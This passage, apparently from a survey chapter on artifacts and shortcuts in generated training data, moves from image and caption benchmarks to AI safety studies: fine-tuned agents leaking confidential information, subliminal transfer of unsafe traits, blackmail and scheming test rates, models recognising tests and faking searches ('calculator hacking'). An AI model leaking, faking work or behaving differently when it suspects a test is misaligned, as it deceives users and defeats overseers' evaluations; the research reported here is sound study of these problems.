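Non-matching edits alone raised the SugarCrepe score by 7 points and lowered the SugarCrepe++ score by 7. A developer who looked only at SugarCrepe would have thought the model was improving overall. Adding matching edits reversed the SugarCrepe++ loss and lowered SugarCrepe by one point, but the final SugarCrepe++ score was only 1.6 points higher than with training on real pairs alone.

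The last row also uses more generated data than the one above it. That probably doesn't explain the difference, because halving the training data in the finished version of the method lowered performance by only 0.3 points on average.

Other ablations test the generated captions and pictures separately. Adding only generated captions raised the average from 69.3% to 74.0%, while adding only generated pictures raised it to 69.8%. Li and Li suspect that artifacts are more pronounced in pictures. Adding both raised the average to 74.5%, and making the pictures more like the original photographs raised it to 75.6%. It reached 77.4% with a further training loss that penalizes the model unless matching pairs outscore non-matching ones by a margin, and that excludes pairs that look mislabelled.

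*VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) instead uses collections of edited real images, on the reasoning that purely generated data has its own biases. This should make the two images in a pair more alike. But if one is an untouched photograph and the other an edited copy, artifacts again appear in only one of them.

### Preferred and rejected answers

A similar problem can arise with language models. In direct preference optimisation, a developer shows a model pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and trains it to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers often save effort by taking the chosen answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from the model being trained, so the label also indicates which model wrote the answer.

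Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared several ways of making these pairs for safety training, using the same 10,000 prompts and six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then tried 100 harmful requests on each trained model and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Averaged over the six models, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Successful attacks |
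| --- | --- | --- |
| From GPT-4o | From the model itself | 54% |
| From a larger open model | From the model itself | 55% |
| Best of a pool from 11 models | Worst of the same pool | 22% |
| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of the model's own answers | 14% |

When GPT-4o supplied the chosen answers, a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected almost perfectly, and the training loss fell nearly to zero within a few steps. The researchers conclude that the models learned style instead of safety. In another mixed-source set, which began at 51%, they tried to remove the obvious differences between chosen and rejected answers. Matching the average length gave 49%, cleaning up the formatting gave 60%, and pairing answers of equal relevance gave 53%. This is a good argument for using the same generator for both, since removing differences one at a time only works if the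 designer can identify the ones that matter.

However, the top and bottom rows differ in more than authorship. In the last two rows, a separate reward model chose the best and worst answers, whereas in the first two the rejected answer might have been safe. The last two rows are therefore the fairer comparison, and the gap between them is 8 points. The gap also depends on the measure. On a second measure, based on keywords in the answers, the pool of 11 models did better (36% against 54%).

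Wang and colleagues also found that safety was best when chosen and rejected answers were moderately easy to separate. If the answers are too alike, the pair may contain little information about safety. Using the same generator for both removes an unwanted difference, but someone still has to check that the answers differ in safety.

### Reconstructing real photographs

A designer can't ask an image generator to rewrite a photograph in its own style as easily as a language model can reword a sentence. Latent diffusion models allow something close, though. The designer passes the photograph x through the encoder and straight back through the decoder,

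x′ = decoder(encoder(x)),

without generating anything in between. The result looks almost the same but has the decoder's marks. If every real photograph in a collection goes through this step, all the classes share those marks.

Much of the research on reconstruction has the opposite purpose, which is to train a classifier to recognize the decoder's marks. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 179,257 photographs and trained a detector to tell the originals from the copies. They reconstructed only one class because they wanted the two classes to match in subject, size and shape and differ only in the decoder's marks. A designer training a bird classifier wants those marks to be the same in both classes, so that the classifier has to learn from the birds, and therefore reconstructs every real photograph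 of both birds.

The detector results are still useful to the bird designer because they show that reconstruction leaves many of the marks that full generation does. Although the detector had trained on no fully generated pictures, it recognised 99.3% of those from Stable Diffusion and 98.5% of those from Midjourney. This agrees with the earlier inpainting experiment, in which an autoencoder alone made photographs look fake to a detector.

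The marks a generator leaves seem to depend little on the subject of the picture. Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained another detector on abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs, paired with reconstructions of the same patterns. It still recognised 99.8% of Stable Diffusion pictures. If the marks are similar on abstract patterns and streets, they are probably similar on landbirds and waterbirds too.

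However, the autoencoder has to match the one used by the generator. The detector trained on photographs detected only 9.6% of pictures from FLUX.1, whose latents have 16 channels, compared with 4 in most versions of Stable Diffusion. Reconstructing photographs with an old autoencoder would do little to hide the differences between them and pictures from a newer generator.

Reconstructing real images with the right autoencoder equalises only the marks that the autoencoder leaves. Marks from the part of the generator that composes the picture, such as a dog with three toes, still appear only in generated pictures. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* cites work in which aligning real and generated images pixel by pixel left differences in their frequencies, and it warns that detectors trained on aligned data still learn unknown shortcuts. A classifier trained on a mixture of reconstructed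 and generated bird pictures could also learn such shortcuts.

### Marks that depend on the label

The equation at the start of this section requires the marks to be equally common under every label. Using one generator doesn't guarantee that, because its output also depends on the instruction. A language model told to change a caption's meaning may make different choices from one told to preserve it, even if the prompts are otherwise identical.

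Li and Li found a sign of this in a variant whose margin loss compared matching captions only with their hard negatives, leaving out the easier comparisons with other captions. With this loss, the smaller of their two networks scored higher on ARO and VL-CheckList, whose wrong captions often contain nonsense, and lower on SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++, which avoid it. Li and Li suggest that the network had learned artifacts in the hard negatives. If so, having the same language model write both kinds of caption had not removed the artifacts. The changes were small, between 0.3 and 1.4 points, and the larger network's score on VL-CheckList fell slightly.

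Part of the difference may come from the scenes being described rather than from the generator. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) gave a language model only the captions from 12 benchmarks and measured the likelihood it assigned to each one. On several benchmarks, including SugarCrepe, likelihood alone often identified the right caption. True captions describe scenes that were actually photographed, and these tend to be common. For example, two people on a beach are more likely to be carrying surfboards than shovels. Changing the caption usually makes the scene less common, however well the generator writes.

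Giving the unusual caption its own picture deals with this better than improving the prose, because "shovels" is then the right answer for one picture. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead joins two images and their captions, then swaps a word between the captions to make the hard negative. The negative has the same words as the correct joined caption, so a rare word can't reveal which is wrong, though an unlikely combination still might.

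Images have the same problem if the generator draws one class worse than another, or if the designer trains a separate copy for each class. Wimmer and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of their security labels, and the repeating patterns in the scans differed between the classes. A single generator for all classes would be safer, but it can still introduce a shortcut, such as a fish in every waterbird's beak.

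### From generated items back to real ones

The simplest way to give every class the same marks is to train only on generated items, but this lowers performance on real data, as it did with the security labels. Li and Li list an earlier method that fine-tuned CLIP only on generated pictures and captions and scored 69.9% on VL-CheckList, against 73.2% for CLIP without any fine-tuning. Almost all of the loss was in relations between objects, where the score fell from 66.7% to 53.8%, while the score for attributes such as colour rose from 67.1% to 70.7%. This may be because the generator often got the relations wrong.

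Reconstruction should lose less, because the scenes remain real. But a classifier trained on reconstructed photographs has no unaltered ones in its training data. The detector trained on abstract patterns suggests how much unfamiliar input can matter. It misclassified about 15% of real photographs as fake, compared with under 1% for a detector trained on photographs. A developer could also reconstruct each photograph the classifier receives after deployment, which takes a single pass through the autoencoder. However, the decoder smooths away fine detail, so this would be a poor choice for scans where the diagnosis depends on that detail.

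## Filtering out failed and revealing edits

Filtering addresses problems that remain even when every class has the same marks, such as a failed edit or a fish in a waterbird's beak. The designer generates more items than the collection needs, checks each one and keeps only those that pass. The main argument for filtering is that replacements are quick to generate. A photographer may wait weeks for a landbird to settle on a lake, while a generator can try again in seconds, so the designer can discard many items. If a share *a* of the output passes, N usable items take about N/*a* attempts.

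*SimCRAFT* (2026) generates records of software agents working with satellite data and uses a simulated execution engine to check each command as the agent issues it. The project rejected 2,197 of 16,200 candidate records (13.6%).

### What a filter can check

The most basic check is whether the target factor changed. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) used an object detector for this in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, which aimed to test and improve CLIP's handling of captions such as "a beach with no people". For one test, they generated 10,000 pairs of pictures, one with a given object and one without it, and used the detector to check that the object was present in the first and absent from the second. For training, a language model listed objects that might be expected in a web picture but weren't in its caption. The detector confirmed that they were absent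 before the language model wrote new captions mentioning their absence.

Fine-tuning on these captions raised CLIP's accuracy at choosing among four captions from 39.2% to 54.4%, while fine-tuning on the original captions lowered it to 34.7%. The main results don't include training on unchecked captions, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the filter.

A detector is only useful if it checks whether the image shows the intended edit. For example, a detector that looks for a landbird and for water will accept an image of a landbird on a lawn beside a lake.

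A hard negative must also be false of its picture, and changing a word doesn't guarantee that. *SugarCrepe* gives the example of "a man and a child sitting on a sofa", which may still be true after "girl" replaces "child". Its researchers compared each new caption with the picture by hand. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, had too many captions for that, so they only used replacement words that did not appear in the annotators' record of the picture's contents. This takes much less work, but it can't catch a supposedly false caption that is true because it describes something the annotators left out.

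A designer might filter image edits by discarding any that an existing classifier mislabels. This is risky if the classifier was trained on the biased photographs that the edits are meant to correct. The standard network in the Waterbirds study misclassified 40% of real pictures in its worst combination of bird and background. If used as a filter, it would probably discard a similar share of good edits with that combination and keep edits that left the background unchanged.

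Checking for plausibility has a similar problem, because designers often generate data to get unusual cases. A strict plausibility filter would remove landbirds on lakes along with birds that have three wings. Checking each part of an item separately would be safer, as would requiring only that implausible items be equally common under every label.

The last check is for label leaks. The designer hides the feature that defines the label and has a model predict the label from the rest. If the model can predict the type of bird with the bird covered up, the surroundings reveal the label. Researchers have used the same idea on human-written inference data by showing a model only one of the two sentences. For image captions, the equivalent is to hide the picture.

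### How SugarCrepe removed the obvious clues

*SugarCrepe* tested older caption benchmarks this way with two text-only models. One, called Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. Each simply chose the caption it scored higher, and the researchers compared the results with those of 17 versions of CLIP that could see the pictures. A text-only model did best on 9 of 10 tasks. These are four of them:

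| Task | Best text-only model | Best CLIP model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARO, relations | 61.7% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 77.0% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 87.9% |

The false captions, which simple programs had written by swapping or replacing words, included "The grass is eating the horse" and "Empty zebras".

To build a better benchmark, the researchers had ChatGPT write the false captions, with instructions to keep them logical and fluent. They then removed any that were still true of the picture. The remaining false captions were much better than the old ones but still tended to score slightly differently from true ones, so the researchers added a third step, adversarial refinement. Adversarial filtering generally means using a model to find and remove items with features that reveal the answer.

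In this version, each pair of captions gets two numbers:

g₁ = grammar score of the true caption − grammar score of the false one

g₂ = plausibility score of the true caption − plausibility score of the false one

Both lie between −1 and 1, so each pair can be plotted as a point in a square. The researchers divided the square into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and matched each cell with the one directly opposite it through the centre. If the true caption is more fluent and more plausible by certain amounts in one cell, the false caption is better by about the same amounts in the opposite cell. They then randomly discarded pairs from the fuller cell until both cells held the same number. With 60 pairs in one cell and 20 in the other, for example, they would keep 20 from each.

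After filtering, the true caption has the higher score only half the time. An odd caption can stay in the benchmark as long as true and false captions are odd equally often. The final set has 7,512 examples and seven types of edit. Vera scored between 49% and 50% on each type and the grammar model scored 50%, while people scored at least 97%.

The method can discard most of the pairs. If the true caption scores higher in a share p of the pairs, and p is above one half, at most 2(1 − p) of the pairs can be kept. Vera scored the true caption higher in 85.7% of the VL-CheckList relation pairs, so balancing its scores there would leave at most 29% of them. If every false caption has the flaw, the opposite cells are empty and no pairs can be kept. *SugarCrepe* therefore leaves out two older kinds of false caption: those with shuffled words, which are almost never fluent, and those with an added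 "no" or "not", which can be identified by that word.

The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP on false captions made by the older programs, then tested it on false captions from both the older and newer programs. Both tests used true captions of the same photographs.

| Fine-tuning | Replaced words, old | Replaced words, SugarCrepe | Swapped words, old | Swapped words, SugarCrepe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
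| True captions only | 77.1% | 84.8% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| With false captions of the same type | 94.5% | 88.3% | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| People (no training) | 95.3% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.5% |

On the old captions, training on hard negatives added 17 points for replacements and 26 for swaps, which brought the model close to human performance. On SugarCrepe, it added 3 to 6 points. Most of the apparent progress seems to have come from learning patterns left by the program that wrote both the training and test captions. The smaller gains are probably at least partly real, though the later work on hard positives suggests that some came from learning to reject altered captions in general.

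### Clues that the filter did not cover

Adversarial refinement makes the label independent of the scores from two particular models, but any other property of the text can still predict the label. *SugarCrepe* acknowledges that the two biases it addresses may not be the only ones. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* tested this by giving other models the same captions, again without the pictures.

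| Model | Added objects | Replaced relations | Average of seven types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar model used in the refinement | 46.2% | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| Related model trained on paraphrases | 88.5% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Related model trained on question pairs | 96.6% | 63.1% | 68.5% |
| flan-t5-xl, a general language model | 97.2% | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Captioning model, shown no picture | 97.8% | 81.6% | 82.4% |
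| CLIP, shown the picture | 77.2% | 69.2% | 72.9% |

The second and third models belong to the same family as the one that did the filtering and differ mainly in their training data, yet they scored far above chance. The captioning model beat CLIP by almost ten points without using the images. It had been fine-tuned on captions from COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's true captions, so its training had covered their usual style and subjects. But it scored 79.0% even before this fine-tuning.

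Caption length explains much of the problem. SugarCrepe creates some of its false captions by adding an object or a description to the true one, which makes the false caption longer. A language model's total log-likelihood for a sentence normally falls with each extra word, so this score favors the shorter caption. The language model LLaMA got 92.0% on added objects when the researchers used the total. When they divided it by length, LLaMA got 16.3%, so choosing the opposite caption would have been right 84% of the time. More than a third of SugarCrepe's examples involve an addition. Even a simple model can use this clue, but the filter didn't remove it because it measured grammar and plausibility, not length.

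Filtering again with more models would help, but each pass would remove more items, and the designer could never be sure of having found every clue. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* argues against relying on filtering afterwards. It recommends drawing true and false captions from the same distribution, for instance by generating both, and making the model match several pictures with several captions at once. This is the remedy from the previous section, with filtering as a supplement.

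### A check based on perplexity

Gandhi and colleagues judged SugarCrepe's three steps impractical for a benchmark with hundreds of thousands of examples. They had a language model suggest replacement words, corrected the grammar automatically, and discarded false captions too similar to the originals. To audit the result, they measured the captions' perplexity with GPT-2, which is higher for text the model predicts less well. If false captions consistently had higher perplexity, a text-only model could pick the true caption by choosing the one with the lowest perplexity.

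Each true caption had four false versions, and for the audit the researchers used only the one whose perplexity was closest to the true caption's. They compared the perplexities of the true and selected false captions using the rank-biserial correlation, r, which is 0 when neither group tends to have higher values and 1 or −1 when the groups don't overlap. They found an r of 0.06 to 0.10 for changed objects and attributes, which they call negligible, and 0.26 to 0.27 for changed relations, which they call small. An r of 0.26 means that the same group has the higher perplexity in about 63% of random pairs of one true and one false caption.

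The researchers describe using the closest version as a worst case, which makes some sense. A text-only model that picks the least surprising caption is right only when the true caption is less surprising than all four false versions. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the rate at which the true caption is less surprising than the closest one. But r doesn't measure that rate, because it compares true captions with false captions from the whole collection, whereas the model compares captions of the same picture.

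Suppose 100 true captions have perplexities of 20, 30, 40 and so on, and the closest false version is always one higher, with the other three higher still. Choosing the lowest perplexity would then be right every time, yet r would be only 0.01. Selecting the closest version makes such a low r more likely, because it brings the two groups' perplexities closer together whether or not the true caption usually has the lowest. The low values are therefore weak evidence that the captions can't be told apart. A simpler and more informative measure would be the share of examples where the true caption has the lowest perplexity of the five, which would be 20% by chance.

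### Errors in the checker

A checker that is right 99.9% of the time still makes about 50 mistakes in 50,000 items. Fifty bad pictures would hardly matter if they were scattered at random. But suppose the edits are meant to turn landbirds into waterbirds while keeping the forest background, and the checker wrongly accepts 50 that changed nothing. The dataset then contains 50 landbirds in forests labelled "waterbird", as many as the real photographs of waterbirds on land in the earlier example. Mistakes are also likely to cluster, since a detector that misses one small, distant bird will probably miss others like it.

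The designer can't work out how many failed edits remain from the checker's overall accuracy alone, because that number also depends on how often the generator fails. Take a checker that is right 95% of the time on both good and bad edits. If 5,000 of 50,000 edits failed, it lets 250 of them through and discards 2,250 good ones. If only 500 failed, it lets 25 through and discards about 2,475 good ones, so when the generator is reliable, most of the edits the filter removes are good.

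Developers also usually measure a checker's accuracy on real data, and it may be lower on generated items. That may be why the age classifier in the CT study so often disagreed with the requested age, although the scans themselves could also have been wrong. To address this, people can check a random sample of the generated items, including ones the filter accepted. To support a claim of 99.9% accuracy with 95% confidence, they would need to check about 3,000 items and find no mistakes.

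A filter that examines items one at a time can't detect that they are too alike. Alhamoud and colleagues studied ConCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained on negated captions built from a template. It learned to distinguish "a dog" from "no dog", but it represented captions about the absence of different objects almost identically. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single template. Each caption may have been correct and grammatical, in which case a filter checking them individually would have passed them all.

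Filtering can also unbalance a collection. If the designer generates 900 landbirds on water and 900 waterbirds on land, and the filter rejects 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, 630 landbirds and 810 waterbirds remain. Generating replacements can make the groups equal again, but the replacements will be the kinds of picture that the generator can produce easily.

A filter also cannot select what the generator never produces. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, planted small artificial marks in a few training images and looked for them in the generators' output. The generators either lost the marks or reproduced the whole training image that contained them, but did not put the marks into new images. If real rare features behave the same way, a filter that looks for them will find either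 nothing or copies of training images. Copies would pass any test of realism, so the designer also needs to check for them.

### Filtered records that still changed behaviour

All of these filters rely on a person or a model recognising that something is wrong. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested what happens when a filter removes only what is recognisably wrong.

The experiment used generated records of agents doing ordinary jobs, such as analysing students' test results. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote about 1,000 records in which the agent also did something harmful to get the job done. For example, it might shut down another program or lower its priority to free up computing power. Gemini then made a filtered version of each record by removing the harmful steps and any reference to them. Gemini also wrote a third set of records that were harmless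 from the start, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a fourth set from the same instructions as the third.

Dixit fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B on each set, and another copy on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples. The main test, from a set of scenarios published by Anthropic, gives the model a chance to leak confidential information, and none of the training records were about leaking.

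| Fine-tuning data | Runs in which the model leaked information |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful, then filtered | 24.6% |
| Harmful, unfiltered | 24.9% |

The rise from 4.6% to 24.9% was measured with the unfiltered records, but filtering lowered the final figure only to 24.6%. That is still well above the 15.5% for records that Gemini wrote as harmless, though more than half of the rise appeared even with those records. Some of it may be a general effect of fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless, but fine-tuning on ToolACE had a much smaller effect.

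Dixit concludes that the harmful intent had spread through the whole record, beyond the harmful steps. That may be right, but the lists of available tools are a more mundane possible explanation. The instructions for the harmful records, but not the harmless ones, asked for one or two extra tools that monitor computing resources. The filter was instructed to leave the opening message, which lists the tools, unchanged, so the filtered records probably still offered monitoring tools that the agent never used. A language model judged all the tool names innocent, but an innocent name could still consistently distinguish the two sets. Removing unused tools from the filtered records, or adding them to the harmless ones, would test this. Dixit suggests replacing the tool names with random synonyms to test whether the effect depends on wording or on the order of the steps.

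The evidence is also narrow. Each rate comes from 1,000 runs of a single prompt, and all the training used one model. Every version scored 0% on the other tests, which looked for scheming and for pretending to be aligned. Blackmail rates stayed below 3% in all versions, too low for firm comparisons.

### Inherited traits are not shortcuts

Dixit relates the result to subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In their experiments, a teacher model generated data unrelated to one of its traits, such as number sequences, and a student model trained on that data acquired the trait. This worked when both models came from the same base model.

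A short calculation suggests why a shared base could matter. Let the student start with weights θ and let the teacher's weights be θ + Δ, where the small change Δ includes whatever produces the trait. On any given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. One small training step towards the teacher's output, using squared error and a learning rate η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The part of this step that points towards the teacher is proportional to

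Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

This can't be negative for any input. Training on number sequences therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's in general, and the trait may transfer too. A filter that checks the numbers would not flag them. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the trait transfers, and it doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights.

It therefore can't explain the leaking result, because Gemini and Claude wrote the records and Llama learned from them. Two 2026 studies that Dixit cites are closer precedents. Draganov and colleagues found that a teacher instructed to have a certain attitude could pass it to students from other model families, even through a fully paraphrased dataset. Dang and colleagues found that an unsafe habit could also pass between families of agents. In these cases, some pattern in the content must carry the trait, but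 nobody has identified it yet.

Unlike a shortcut, a trait can pass to the student without predicting a label. The student learned to imitate the agent records, and a trait that appears evenly across the data is just as easy to imitate. Putting every class through the same generator would therefore not stop the student from inheriting the trait, and might give the student more examples of it.

The two problems also need different tests. Hiding part of an item can expose a label leak, but a trait appears only in the trained model's behaviour, possibly in a situation unlike anything in the data. General safety benchmarks may also miss it. In Dixit's experiment, scores on four of them got worse by similar amounts in all the fine-tuned models, even though the model trained on ToolACE leaked far less than the others. Changing the source of the data did reduce leaking. Asking for harmless records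 from the start lowered the rate by about nine points, and having Claude write them lowered it by another four or five.

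## Making generated data more realistic, or starting from real material

Most of the remedies so far try to stop a model from using the artifacts a generator leaves. The fourth remedy is to produce fewer artifacts. Some researchers expect generators to improve until no network can tell their output from real data. Others would start with real photographs or conversations and generate as little as possible.

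### The case for better generators

If generated images of landbirds on water had exactly the same distribution as photographs of landbirds on water, adding them would be like finding more photographs. The designer wouldn't have to identify any marks or label any backgrounds.

The generator may not need to be perfect. In the replay study's linear derivation, the classifier labels real photographs correctly once the difference between sources is smaller than the difference between classes. Developers have also mostly tuned generators to please people, so the artifacts might shrink a lot if developers tried to reduce them.

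### Training a generator against its detectors

Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers*, tried this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generators already train against one detector, the discriminator. The researchers trained a pool of ordinary GANs, froze them, and trained separate classifiers to tell their pictures from real ones. They then trained new generators to fool those classifiers as well, trained new classifiers on the new pictures, and repeated the cycle. A generator in these later rounds minimised

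−[log D(x) + φ Σ log Cⱼ(x)],

where x is a generated picture, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate that x is real, each Cⱼ(x) is the same estimate from an earlier round's classifier, and φ sets how much the classifiers count.

One experiment used DCGAN, a small generator, for handwritten digits, and another used StyleGAN2, a much more capable one, for faces. When φ was large, DCGAN could fool the classifier it trained against but not others of the same kind, and its digits deteriorated. StyleGAN2 learned to fool unseen classifiers early in training, with φ at only 0.001. The experiments also used different images, so the generator's size may not be the only reason for the different results.

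These are the shares of generated faces that the classifiers detected in each round:

| Round | Classifiers from earlier rounds | Newly trained classifiers | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 99.3% | 36.98 |
| 1 | 3% | 99.6% | 36.62 |
| 2 | 1–4% | 95.7% | 36.67 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 93.1% | 36.39 |
| 4 | 1–5% | 85.8% | 36.83 |

The generators had replaced their old artifacts with new ones without lowering image quality. A generator whose images evade every existing detector could therefore still give a bird classifier a shortcut, because the classifier would be trained on the new images and could learn their artifacts.

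The decline to 85.8% may not indicate progress, because these classifiers were trained on pictures from 15 generators and tested on pictures from 10 others. Pathak and Dufour suggest that separately trained generators were starting to leave different marks. A designer usually uses one generator, so a classifier only has to learn that generator's marks.

Generators trained to fool one type of network were also less effective at fooling others. Those trained against a ResNet-50 classifier got 95% of their faces past other ResNet-50 classifiers, but Inception-v3 classifiers still detected about half.

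### How easily networks can trace newer images

GANs are no longer the leading image generators, but diffusion models also leave detectable marks. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2025) trained ordinary image classifiers to distinguish ImageNet photographs from images made by generators trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 was right 99.87% of the time for SiT-XL, a model related to diffusion models, and 99.69% of the time for a strong GAN.

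A classifier's accuracy limits how similar the real and generated pictures can be. If its accuracy is *a* on equal numbers of each, the share of real pictures it labels real minus the share of generated pictures it labels real is 2*a* − 1, which is 0.997 for SiT-XL. The largest possible difference is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Some of the gap may come from how people compressed and resized the photographs, but a bird classifier could use those differences too.

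Classifiers can also distinguish between generators. With 5,000 to 10,000 training pictures per source, a linear classifier on top of a pretrained network sorted pictures by source (photographs or one of three text-to-image models) with 88% to 92% accuracy. A classifier could barely distinguish the smallest and largest models of one family (50% to 59% accuracy), although their pictures differ in quality. Making a generator bigger may therefore improve its pictures without much changing the artifacts that identify it.

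Networks mostly failed in one condition, when they were trained from scratch on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. They scored 53% to 57%, while networks pretrained on ImageNet scored from 89% to almost 100% on pictures of that size. Developers often start from a pretrained network because it requires less training data, and this may make the marks easier to learn.

These results are all for images. Wang and colleagues' preference experiment used text, but it compared two models with each other, so it doesn't measure how well a network can tell a model's writing from a person's.

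As with the fake-image detectors, high accuracy here shows only that a model could use the marks. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* showed that a classifier can be right on generated animals and wrong on real ones, but it had to deliberately mislabel the real animals in the training data to get this result. The same paper reports that errors on real and generated images are correlated, even though the two kinds of image seem to overlap very little.

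### Better-looking pictures can teach less

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* tested whether newer generators make better training data. Its researchers used thirteen open text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025 to generate 500 images each for every one of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a classifier on each model's images and tested it on real photographs. When the prompts contained only the class name, newer generators tended to produce worse classifiers. Models that followed prompts more accurately also tended to do worse.

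Every class came from the same generator, so a cue that separates real from generated pictures can't explain the decline. The paper suggests two other causes, poor texture and a loss of variety. Training on generated pictures came much closer to matching training on real ones when classifiers saw only depth maps, which keep shapes and remove surfaces, than when they saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. To assess variety, the researchers measured density, which counts how many generated pictures fall close to real ones, and coverage, which is the share of real pictures that have a generated one nearby. Detailed prompts improved accuracy on real photographs, but the generated pictures became more concentrated, with high density and low coverage.

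Developers select generators partly for attractive pictures, but a generator can make each picture more convincing while covering less of what real photographs show. In the security-label study too, better image-quality scores did not mean better training data. Developers could instead select generators for how useful their images are for training, but these results give little reason to expect that usefulness to improve on its own as generators advance.

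### Searching for real photographs

If a generator was trained on a large archive of photographs, a designer might do better to search the archive for training images than to generate them. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LAION-2B, the collection of captioned web images it was trained on. For each of five recognition tasks, they generated images of the classes and also retrieved real ones, either by searching captions for the class name or by using CLIP to find images that matched it. They filtered both sets and fine-tuned CLIP on each.

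Geng and colleagues found that training on real images retrieved from an archive matched or beat training on generated images on every task they tested. In classifying aircraft models, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. On ImageNet, generated images sometimes lowered accuracy when retrieved ones raised it. The gap remained even with more generated images than the archive could supply. Geng and colleagues attribute the gap partly to artifacts such as blur and partly to errors in the details that distinguish similar classes.

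They also give a theoretical reason to expect no advantage from the generator. Let T be whatever the classifier needs to know, D the archive, and S the pictures generated from it. By the data processing inequality,

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; D),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However, this compares the generated pictures with the whole archive. A retrieved set is only a part of the archive, so the inequality doesn't say which of the two is better, and the experiments carry most of the argument. The prompts also came from a language model, which could add knowledge that the archive lacks.

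*When Pretty Isn't Useful*, a follow-up, did not repeat the comparison with retrieval, but its results make it doubtful that a 2025 generator would close the gap by itself.

Retrieval can have the same source problem, though. Suppose a designer keeps the 2,000 bird photographs and adds retrieved ones only to the rare groups. The retrieved photographs are then a second source, and they may differ from the originals in compression, size or camera. The argument that adding pictures can't remove the link still applies, because it doesn't depend on how the pictures were made. Geng and colleagues retrieved images for every class, so their results don't test this. A designer could likewise retrieve both common and rare combinations.

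### Continuing real conversations

Developers of language models can start from records of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. OpenAI could then estimate, before release, how often the new model would misbehave.

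They used three measures of how test-like these conversations seemed to one model, GPT-5.2. For one measure, a separate copy of the model classified each transcript as a test or real use. The other two were based on signs in the model's written reasoning that a conversation seemed like a test.

| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
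| Model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

In the simulated deployments, all three rates were within 2.6 times those of real use, which puts the first at no more than about 14%. This is good evidence that real material removes most of the usual cues, but the case was favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference in style.

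The parts that are still artificial can also cause errors. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than to the choice of conversations.

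Simulating tools is harder when a model edits files or runs programs. In a separate experiment on coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a language model simulated the tools' responses, and another model tried to pick the real session from each pair. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

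### Realistic software and unusual tasks

Safety tests often need situations that no recorded conversation contains, so their designers have to write them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model might recognise such a test. Environment-driven awareness comes from unrealistic surroundings, such as a suspiciously convenient tool, while task-driven awareness comes from the task itself, even when the surroundings are realistic.

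Researchers took records of their own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had a simulator recreate the same ordinary tasks in an imitation of Claude Code's software. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models still recognized scenarios as tests when they offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes.

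The odds that a model should assign to being in a test show why both parts matter. With t for the task and e for the environment,

odds of a test = prior odds × P(t | test) / P(t | use) × P(e | t, test) / P(e | t, use).

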